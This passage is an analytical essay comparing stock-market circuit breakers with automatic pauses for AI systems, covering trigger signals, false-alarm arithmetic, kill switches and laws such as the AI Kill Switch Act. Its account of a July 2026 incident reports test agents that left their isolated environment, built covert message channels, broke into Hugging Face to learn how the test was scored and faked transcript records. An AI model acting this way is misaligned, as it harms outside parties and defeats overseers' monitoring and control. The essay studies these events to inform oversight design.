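American experience supports the first explanation more than the second. In October 1997 the US thresholds were equivalent to falls of about 4.5 and 7.1 per cent, almost the same as China's, and the market there also fell from the first to the second within 24 minutes of reopening. The exchanges then moved the thresholds much further apart. In March 2020 the first halt came at 7 per cent and the second was set at 13 per cent, which the index did not reach on any of the four days when trading halted. American and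 Chinese investors differ and each crash had its own causes, but both bad episodes had a narrow gap between thresholds.

Chinese shares might have fallen as far on those two days without a circuit breaker, only more slowly. The regulator withdrew the rule instead of widening its thresholds, so China never tested a better version.

### What happens after trading restarts

The most optimistic findings about market-wide breakers come from the March 2020 halts, though they are mixed. Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that shares became more volatile and quoted spreads widened immediately after each reopening. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Li and Yao concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market overall, despite making trading conditions worse at first.

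Buyers returned to the worst-hit shares, as the Brady task force had hoped they would after a halt, but bargain hunters also do this after many steep falls without one. Nandini Sukumar, chief executive of the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, told Markets Media that the halts had "contributed to alleviating the pressure in the financial market". Her members designed the rules and run them, so her view is not neutral. Chen pointed out that trading showed no obvious signs of dysfunction as the index neared the threshold in March 2020, and thought that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

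Single-share pauses are easier to study because there are thousands of them. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, used Nasdaq order-book data on the pauses that US exchanges introduced after the 2010 crash, comparing changes in paused shares with changes in others. They found that pauses tended to break a price trend and improved price discovery, the process by which trading finds what a share is worth, but that volatility and spreads rose after the pause. According to Goldstein and Kavajecz's summary, Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) also found that the NYSE's discretionary halts in individual shares increased volatility, as well as volume, and doubted that the halts helped to spread information.

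A halt could plausibly both calm a market and make it more volatile. During the pause, traders take in the news and revise their orders, so the price can move a long way when trading restarts. That movement counts against the halt in a study of volatility, but in its favour in a study of price discovery if the new price is closer to the right one. Regulators could therefore disagree about whether the same reopening went well, depending on whether they want calm or accurate prices.

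Halts are not guaranteed to make prices more accurate either. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, studied E-mini halts that began immediately after the release of economic statistics. They compared the price change across each halt with the change that other market data implied the news should have caused, and found that prices mostly overshot. They also showed that standard methods for measuring the effect of news fail around such halts, because the price takes time to reach its new level and because whether a halt happens depends on the size of the jump. Some earlier estimates of how well prices adjust after a pause may have this problem.

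Halts seem to have little long-run effect on prices. *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (Lauterbach and Ben-Zion, 1993) found that halts on the Tel Aviv exchange in October 1987 reduced order imbalances at the next day's opening and the initial loss, but had no effect on where prices ended up. That exchange also published order imbalances for an hour before its auction, which is close to what Greenwald and Stein's argument requires. The MIT Golub Center's overview of the theoretical work similarly describes halts as often delaying price movements instead of preventing them.

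Researchers broadly agree that trading is rougher for a while after a halt and that halts do little to change where prices eventually settle. They disagree about whether halts improve the reopening price and how much a visible threshold speeds up selling. South Korea's 2026 halts could help answer the second question because the same threshold triggered so many halts in one year, but researchers have yet to study them.

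## Signals that could trigger an automatic pause of AI systems

Every automatic trading halt depends on a number, usually a price, that a computer can check without human judgment. AI systems also produce such numbers, such as how much power a data centre draws or how many messages agents send each other, but it is harder to find one that reliably indicates danger.

### What a usable trigger needs

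A trigger for an automatic pause has to be measurable while the danger is still developing. It needs a normal level, so that a computer can tell what is unusual. It should be hard to manipulate, whether to avoid a pause or to cause one. It should rarely give false alarms, because each one interrupts people who have done nothing wrong and gives them a reason to switch the trigger off.

The S&P 500 does well on the first three. A new value arrives every second, the previous close serves as the normal level, and moving 500 share prices at once is very expensive. Share indices have a mixed record on false alarms. The US circuit breaker seldom triggers, but officials judged its first halt unnecessary, and South Korea's triggered at least ten times in 2026.

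A share price also measures harm fairly directly, since a fall is a loss to shareholders. Most AI signals are only indirect signs of harm. A data centre's high power draw harms nobody in itself, so it justifies a pause only if it is good evidence of something harmful.

| Signal | Who sees it | How soon | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power draw of a data centre | Its operator and electricity supplier | Seconds or minutes | Shows how much computing is going on, not what it is for |
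| Outgoing network traffic | The operator and its network provider | Seconds | Ordinary traffic is heavy and mostly encrypted |
| Type of workload (training or running a model) | The operator, with the right tools | Hours or days | The tools are unfinished |
| Rate of an agent's actions | The company running the agent | Seconds | Varies with the task and with demand |
| Contact with systems outside the task | The company running the agent, and sometimes the owner of the other system | Seconds, if monitors cover the route | Contact can pass through an approved service |
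| Messages between agents | The company running them | Seconds, if monitors cover the channel | Agents can improvise channels |
| Seizure of accounts, permissions or machines | The owner of the affected system | Seconds to weeks | Staff and ordinary software create accounts too |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | The developer and any outside testers | Days or weeks | Show what a model can do, not what it is doing |
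| Outages and incident reports | The public | Minutes for an outage, often days for its cause | Many possible causes |

### Data centres

Training a frontier model is hard to hide. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the science magazine Nautilus that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train, on more than 100,000 chips at one site. He and the philosopher Wesley Holliday helped write an October 2026 proposal to stop such training for about ten years by making only chips that run existing models. Their concern is whether countries could check that others were keeping such an agreement, and a signal that takes weeks to read is good enough for that.

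An emergency pause needs a faster and more specific signal than power draw, which looks much the same whether a data centre is answering customers' questions or running agents that are attacking another company. Training and running a model put different demands on the chips, but much of modern training involves running the model on tasks and then adjusting its weights, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Fithian also says that the tools for verifying what chips are doing are still in development.

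Outgoing network traffic is more useful for detecting the theft of model weights. A large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so sending out a copy should be noticeable unless the thief does it slowly enough to hide it among ordinary traffic.

### Agents

Limits on the rate of actions already work in finance. In Citigroup's mistaken sale in 2022, the controls on the rate of order messages suspended far more orders than the control based on price. A normal rate is harder to define for an AI agent than for an order system, which does one kind of work, because an agent may read three web pages for one task and run ten thousand commands for the next. Contact with systems outside the task is a clearer signal. If a task requires no internet access, a single connection is enough to trigger a pause.

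Some dangers appear only when agents work together. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that a network of agents could develop general abilities that none of its members has. They propose monitoring the difficulty of the tasks that groups of agents can solve, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether small clusters of agents start exchanging a lot of information over long periods. Because such abilities might build up gradually, they suggest that fixed thresholds may need to be combined with trend monitoring. This is sensible, since fixed thresholds can miss gradual change, just as US price bands miss slow declines. But a trend takes time to establish, so it suits a planned slowdown better than an instant stop.

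How much of such a network anyone can see depends on who runs it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and the open internet, where no one is in charge. A company can count the messages among its own agents, but on the open internet it sees only the messages its agents send and receive, and no equivalent of a stock market's exchanges or data processors combines the rest into one feed. The report also warns that agents might hide messages from monitors, take over shared infrastructure, or act faster than people can intervene.

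### Tests and public reports

Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and can decide beforehand which results would stop a release or a training run. Such a rule is automatic in the same sense as a trading halt. Because test results take days or weeks, however, the rule can stop the next step in development but not an incident already under way.

People can also disagree about what a result means. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies stop dangerous systems, recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, three days after the company had released one of them to the public. Officials cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. A rule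 agreed in advance would have had to define how serious a bypass must be to trigger a pause.

Most incident reports arrive after the harm. Perez had two language models classify reports of harm from AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of 1,213 cases. That figure probably overstates how often people fail to stop AI systems, because incidents stopped early may never be reported. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wants companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such logs would show the normal level of misbehaviour, which anyone setting a threshold for a pause needs to know.

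### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day, and one of them is dangerous. The company's monitor catches 99 per cent of dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. These figures are invented.

False alarms per day = 999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

True alarms per day = 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1

Share of alarms that are real = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1 per cent

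If each alarm stopped every agent, the company would have to stop about every minute and a half. If staff instead spent ten minutes checking each alarm, the company would need about 21 people working eight-hour shifts each day, and they would find one real case a day. Catching a larger share of real cases would barely help, because the false alarms come from the large number of harmless runs. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless run in a million.

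The same monitor works much better as a circuit breaker for a group of agents. On a normal day it produces about 1,000 alarms, and chance usually moves that total by about 30 either way. If 700 agents start misbehaving together, the total jumps to about 1,700. A rule that paused everything at 1,200 alarms would catch them and would almost never trigger by chance, but it would miss a single dangerous run. The low rate of mistaken pauses also depends on false alarms being independent of each other, which they may not be. For example, a software update that makes many harmless runs look odd could push the total past 1,200.

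### Deciding without seeing everything

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) treats circuit breakers for AI agents as a problem of control under partial observation. The company never sees whether a run is dangerous, and has to decide whether to act based only on an alarm that is sometimes wrong. Nagaraj and Lee, both economists in the Federal Reserve system, describe the paper as preliminary and its numbers as illustrative.

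A simple version of the decision compares two costs. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm that a pause would prevent, and C the cost of pausing for nothing. Pausing is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

With the invented figures above, p is about 0.001, so a pause is worthwhile only if it would prevent harm more than about a thousand times the cost of a needless pause. That threshold is about $1,000 if pausing one run costs $1, and about $1 billion if pausing every agent costs $1 million. A signal too weak to justify stopping every agent can therefore justify stopping one.

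A second monitor can strengthen the signal. If it is as accurate as the first and errs independently, it repeats only about one of the first monitor's thousand false alarms, so roughly half the runs that both monitors flag are dangerous. If both rely on the same underlying model, though, they may make the same mistakes. Nagaraj and Lee prove a limit of this kind on detection, which adding more monitors cannot remove. They also sort possible violations by how well monitors can observe them.

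In their model, the chance that irreversible harm eventually happens is the same under every rule for monitoring and pausing. Only measures taken beforehand, such as depending less on a single AI model, can lower it. The result is unsurprising, because the model in effect assumes that the controller's actions don't affect when the irreversible step happens. That assumption fits a harmful act that takes a moment and gives no visible warning. It fits much less well when agents spend days getting into position, because a pause during those days can prevent the last step. The result is therefore a good reason to put triggers on early, reversible steps instead of on the harm itself.

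### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to find and use weaknesses in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model OpenAI never meant to release. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the agents in a closed environment without direct internet access.

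No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some were probably impossible. Agents working on these looked for ways around the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal service for software packages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

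OpenAI's own technical report, also published on 26 August, shows that several of the candidate signals were visible before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who saw it | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal OpenAI team | OpenAI's report mentions no stop |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network | A security monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Staff traced it to the test and advised that stopping the run was not required |
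| 5 July | The package service had crashed under heavy agent activity | A monitoring system, then staff, who found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents on the internet again, with a new message board | OpenAI reports no alert | None |
| 11–13 July | The break-in | Hugging Face's detection system | Hugging Face cut off the access without knowing its source |
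| 19 July | Unusual account activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

METR's investigation did not cover safeguards or OpenAI's response, so the account of who saw what inside the company is OpenAI's own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised that account as showing that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

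Contact with outside systems would have given the most useful warning, because agents reached the internet shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, more than three days before they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. The test was meant to have no internet access, so even one connection was abnormal. But the connections ran through the package service, which had a legitimate reason to fetch files from outside. A monitor that watched only the agents' own connections would have missed them.

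The number of messages between agents would have been almost as good a signal. More than 50 agents had joined the main board within hours of its first message and sent over a thousand messages. OpenAI gave its models an official tool for working together, but these agents used a channel of their own, so a count of messages in the official tool would have stayed at zero. A count of requests to the package service would probably have jumped.

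The signs that Tomašev and colleagues describe were also present. METR found that the group reached milestones that a single agent probably couldn't have reached, even over a long run, and that one agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active. This analysis was far from real time, as METR's three investigators needed six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of AI use to complete it.

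Agents also tampered with some of the evidence. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained false records of commands or their results. The cases METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed larger ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless METR's transcripts differed from those logs, and neither report resolves this. Either way, a trigger that relies only on agents' own records is easier to manipulate than one that uses connection counts recorded where agents cannot alter them.

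An even earlier signal appeared during training. When OpenAI later searched its training records, it found that agents had sent each other unauthorised messages at a fairly constant rate, but the more serious cases, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, had risen sharply. A trigger based on the total number of unauthorised messages would have missed this rise. OpenAI now plans to set thresholds for intervening during training.

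Hugging Face's system, which uses language models to sort security records, raised the alarm by connecting several signals, according to SecurityBrief UK. The company saw the effects of the attack but not where it came from. OpenAI had the records of its agents' actions but did not know the agents had reached Hugging Face. Two stock exchanges in the same position would both have been watching the same price. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. The two companies did not find out until 20 July that they had been looking at the same stolen credentials.

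On 27 June OpenAI had the signal but decided not to stop. On 5 July it did take the package service offline, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board, and tests resumed two days later. An automatic rule would have taken the June decision away from the on-call staff, who had a harmless-sounding explanation, that the activity came from a test. OpenAI's new procedure is a partial step towards such a rule. Its monitors page staff at any hour when they raise a severe alert, and teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Limit up-limit down similarly pauses trading in a share unless the market clears the problem within 15 seconds. OpenAI is also working on ending tests automatically when nobody answers.

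The rule would have helped on 19 July, when agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, while staff were investigating. It might not have helped on 27 June, when staff quickly established what was scanning the network. Whether that alert was a false alarm depends on whether the rule is meant to detect intruders or any activity that isn't allowed.

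OpenAI also says that its present system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote very openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its methods with this incident in mind, and it does not say how often the system raises false alarms. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. The attack had taken place over a weekend.

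### The outages of November 2026

Four months later, there was a run of failures that might have set off a trigger based on outages. IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* lists 13 technology, banking and aviation services with reported faults from 11 November onwards. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) reported that many people suspected a cyberattack, possibly one using AI, but US officials insisted that a cyberattack was not the cause.

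Most of the reported causes were mundane. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, linked its failure to a flood of data and work on a new router. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The National Security Agency's network had slowed during scheduled maintenance. Nine of the 13 organisations confirmed a fault, and none of those nine blamed hackers. The other four entries came from customers' reports to a tracking website, and two of the banks among them said their systems were working normally.

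AI may have played an indirect part in the global tech outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said organisations were patching and upgrading their systems at the same time. Specialists quoted in *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) think AI models are finding software flaws faster than companies can safely fix them. The homeland security secretary relayed an unnamed industry contact's suggestion that AI tools had overwhelmed older systems, but this is weak evidence.

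A rule that paused all AI agents once five major services failed within a week would almost certainly have triggered, but the pause would not have repaired a router in Arkansas or a bug at a bank. It might have prevented some later faults if rushed AI-assisted patching was a cause, but it would also have taken away tools that engineers were using for repairs. Stopping a service as a precaution is also disruptive. According to IBTimes UK's *NSA's Classified Communications Network Goes Down*, the FAA halted departures nationwide for about four and a half hours on 13 November, and airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, although not all because of the halt.

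A rule could avoid this mistake by waiting until someone had established that AI was responsible, but it would then be too slow to be automatic. Microsoft, one of the nine, expected to publish its final explanation on 20 November, nine days after the first fault.

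## Who could stop AI systems, and whether a stop would hold across companies and countries

Nobody could have paused every AI agent during the outages of November 2026, whatever the trigger, because no organisation controls them all. When the S&P 500 crosses a threshold, one message leads every US venue to stop trading shares. With an AI agent, one organisation trains the model, another may own the data centre, a third puts the agent to work, and each can stop only its own part. According to Perez, whoever has the legal authority to stop a system may lack the technical means, and whoever sees the danger first may have neither. During the break-in of July 2026, Hugging Face saw the danger, but only OpenAI could have ended it at its source.

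### Who can stop what

The speeds in this table are rough, and leave out the time people need to notice a problem and make a decision.

| Layer | What it can switch off | Speed | Automatic part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's organisation | Its own agents, and the passwords and keys they use | Seconds | Limits on orders, spending or losses, where someone has installed them |
| Developer | Its own model, for one customer or for everyone | Minutes to hours | Filters that block or divert single requests |
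| Cloud provider | The machines and connections it rents out | Minutes | No agreed trigger for AI incidents |
| Chip | Any chip whose permission to run has ended | Depends on how often the permission needs renewing | The stop itself, but such chips are only a proposal |
| State | Whatever the law lets it order the others to stop | Hours to weeks | None |

A model only produces output. An ordinary program holds the necessary passwords and turns that output into action, such as sending an email or placing an order. Perez points out that conventional measures such as revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop the program whatever the model produces. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has developed a product called Agent Kill Switch that works this way. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an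 operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

A person still has to decide to use such a switch, and the system has to check who is giving the order. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

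The developer's reach is much wider. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to a news report that Perez cites, it had 90 minutes to take down the public one. In their published safety policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to delaying or withholding models in some circumstances, but Perez found that none of the policies provides for halting a model already in use.

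A cloud provider, which rents out computing power in its data centres, can cut off a customer's machines without the customer's help. It usually can't tell what those machines are doing, so it would need somebody else to tell it when to act, and it would stop the customer's harmless work along with the dangerous work.

Chips could be built to stop unless their licences are renewed, so that a stop wouldn't depend on somebody triggering a kill switch. Axios recounts that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid operating licence. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a similar idea, in which an extra processor holds a cryptographic certificate that a regulator might have to renew periodically. If licences lasted a day, a regulator could stop every licensed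 chip within a day by not renewing them. But a fault in the regulator's computers would also stop every licensed chip, including those used by hospitals, unless it was repaired before the licences expired. Longer licences would make that accident less likely but an emergency stop slower.

### Four hundred trading agents

The best evidence for automatic stops close to the agent comes from a simulated market. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, first gave three language models a position to manage and showed each one a fake headline. All three sold everything, as they also did in response to an actual hoax from 2000, a fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes.

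Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents that behaved like these models into a simulated market. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold its whole position in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Even without an attack, the presence of 400 agents that sold as prices dropped deepened a fall the size of the one in May 2010 from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent.

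Limit up-limit down did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. Prices presumably fell too little or too briefly to keep orders at the edge of the price band for the required 15 seconds.

Two controls outside the model removed both effects: a fast path that froze an agent's orders without waiting for the model to answer, and a hard limit on losses. The result held across 15 variations of the set-up. Without such controls, an agent that needs several seconds to process a crash may sell before it has finished, and the model that misread the headline also decides whether to stop.

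Agents in a real market would differ more from each other than 400 copies of three models do, so the simulation probably overstates how often a single headline would cause a crash. But Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents, and none described a way to halt trading without consulting the model. Of the seven that had released their code, none had code outside the model that limited losses or holdings. These are academic designs, and a brokerage that uses one may add its own limits.

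Knight Capital's faulty router needed the same kind of stop, since price-based halts missed it too.

### Breakers for a building, a country and the world

A limit on one agent doesn't help when a problem involves many companies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, therefore proposes circuit breakers at three levels. A facility would have automatic kill switches, limits on how fast agents may make decisions, and points at which a person must approve the next step. A national government could order emergency shutdowns, divide up its networks and control who gets computing power. International agreements would let several countries shut systems down together and separate their networks.

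Gruetzemacher also sorts incidents into three classes by how much disruption it is worth accepting to stop them.

| Class | Scale of the stop | For accidents | For AI systems working against people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Up to one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating the system |
| 1 | Cloud regions, networks, robots | Emergency shutdown orders, dividing national networks | Network shutdowns, denying the system computing power |
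| 2 | Power and other critical infrastructure | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

He considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm would itself be a disaster. A widespread shutdown could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. As a possible exception, he suggests automatic breakers with extreme thresholds for incidents in which people could no longer carry out a shutdown themselves.

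Gruetzemacher defines circuit breakers as automatic, but several of his national examples are powers that an official must decide to use, such as the authority to demand an emergency shutdown. The official may hesitate or decline. Of the three levels, only the facility level clearly has automatic circuit breakers.

He also argues that governments could introduce circuit breakers now without losing much political support, because markets, power grids and nuclear plants already have them. This is convincing for a single data centre but less so for a national breaker, since the US share market got one only after the 1987 crash, and over objections from parts of the industry.

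Much of the technology for a wider stop exists, but not the parts that would make it automatic. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) listed 35 measures that governments might need to jointly halt AI work. They judged that 15 faced no technological hurdle, 12 needed significant effort, and eight lacked even a working prototype.

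| Measure | Readiness |
| --- | --- |
| Tracking shipments of AI chips | High |
| Inspecting data centres | High |
| Monitoring or restricting work at the data centre | High |
| Limiting the release of model weights | High |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Medium |
| Making chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Medium |
| Monitoring or restricting work through features built into chips | Low |
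| Monitoring or restricting work through software | Low |
| Monitoring consumers' computers | Low |

These grades cover only the technology. Inspecting a data centre is technically easy, but one government may refuse to let another do it. Barnett and colleagues describe their assessments as preliminary.

### What governments may order

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) is a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices, and companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

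These companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
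- It concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal its developer or operator had not intended, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

Each step requires a person to decide. The secretary must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and then "may" order a response, which must be proportionate. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, not officials, would carry out the order. The company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stands in the meantime.

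The triggers are also poorly suited to an automatic rule. A computer can't tell whether a system has concealed an intention, and nobody can count the deaths or damage until they have happened. Companies would have up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it.

Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. That would be ruinous for a company that only just met the revenue test, since it earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. A company earning $10 billion a year from a model takes in about $27 million a day, so it could lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. The secretary could also ask the Attorney General to go to court, which would probably matter more to a company of that size.

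The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The break-in at Hugging Face started in a test, and Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. That is the natural reading, but the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and a lawyer could argue that agents attacking another company's servers had left that environment.

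The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters cannot have written the exclusion with that incident in mind. The date also weakens the claim in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu hoped to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January. House Democrats have since elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the next House, so the proposal is likely to return if it fails this year.

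California nearly adopted a similar requirement in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed the bill. Perez found no binding stop provision in SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. California's AI Transparency Act does contain one, but it applies to a company's right to use a licensed system, not to the system itself.

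Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already require a provider of a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to take the same steps if a model's risks are unacceptable, but each company judges the risks of its own models.

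The Act will also require systems it classes as high-risk to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The people overseeing the system can press the button, but no public authority can. If a high-risk system breaks the rules, a national authority must give its operator at most fifteen working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. This gives authorities less discretion than the American proposal does, but the process is much too slow for an emergency.

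| Power | Who decides | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | US Secretary of Homeland Security | After a listed incident |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Commerce Department | No published standard for AI models |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | European Commission | When it judges a measure necessary |
| South Korea's emergency shutdown | Head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body |
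| Vietnam's 2025 AI law | Developer or provider, or the responsible agency | After a serious incident |

None of these powers takes effect automatically. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop something or be able to stop it. Three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, concern a system in operation. The other four restrict a service or someone's use of it.

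### For and against a power to stop

Half of US adults said that AI development should pause, according to a poll cited in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare. But Klaassen and Frazier consider it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

The June order against Anthropic is their best example. In another Lawfare article, which Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government showed that it has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent law on when to use it. Anthropic disputed the order but accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe models if the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Brady task force had similarly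 argued for agreeing on trading halts in advance.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the AI Kill Switch Act immediately against a cyber intrusion. The July break-in supports his view, because OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until a week later, and until then the secretary would have had nobody to send an order to. His objection is weaker against dangers that last for weeks, such as a flaw in a model used by millions of people. The June order shows that officials can have a model withdrawn within hours once they know whose it is.

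He also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and then stop competing to be safer. Most safety rules carry that risk, but it would be more serious here if the standard covered only the ability to shut down, since a company could meet it without having anyone ready to carry out a shutdown.

Perez argues that a single kill switch can't govern a technology whose parts belong to different organisations. He would require each organisation that can stop part of an AI system to maintain that ability, let the government order emergency stops at the computing infrastructure level, and give authorities access to the evidence that justifies them. His study of incidents supports some of this. When AI spread false or harmful information or caused economic harm, people mostly could intervene, but nobody had clear authority to do so. When vehicles,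 robots or other autonomous systems caused harm, the technical means to intervene were mostly missing. A law that granted only authority would therefore do little about AI agents.

Needless stops can also do harm. Perez wants any law to weigh that harm against the harm from failing to stop a system when necessary, and under the AI Kill Switch Act the secretary must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But neither approach sets a threshold in advance, so a company couldn't predict a stop order the way a trader can predict a market-wide halt.

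### Where the work would go

If a government or developer stopped one model, the model's customers could switch to another. Anthropic claimed in June that other public models were about as capable as the two it had to withdraw. An organisation can also build an agent program that switches to a second model when the first stops responding. The program would keep the same passwords and continue the same task after a brief interruption.

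When a developer withdraws a model, every user loses it, but agents that were using it can continue with another model. When the user's organisation revokes an agent's passwords, the agent loses its access whichever model it uses, but other organisations' agents are unaffected. A pause meant to hold across companies would need both kinds of stop, or a stop at the data centres where all the models run.

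Limited computing capacity would slow customers' move to other providers. Suppose four providers each have 100 units of computing power and use 90. If one of them stops, its customers need 90 units elsewhere, but the other three have only 30 to spare. A third of the work can move and the rest has to wait. Stock exchanges have less of this protection, because matching one more order takes almost no extra computing power.

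A justified pause at one AI provider could set off false alarms at others. If the remaining providers had automatic pauses based on unusual activity, the sudden arrival of the paused provider's customers might trigger them.

### The gain from not pausing

A company that pauses alone loses business to the others, and it may choose to keep going even when a pause would be good for everyone. Let H be the harm that might happen, d the amount by which a pause lowers its probability, s the share of the harm that would fall on the company, and L the business it would lose. The company gains from pausing only if

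s × d × H > L

while the pause is worthwhile overall if d × H is greater than the total cost to everybody. Suppose a pause would remove a 1 per cent chance of $10 billion of harm, an expected saving of $100 million. The company would bear a tenth of the harm, so its own expected saving is $10 million. If pausing costs it $20 million in lost customers, it will carry on. If all its competitors paused at the same time, few customers could leave, and the cost might fall to $5 million. Then it would gain by pausing.

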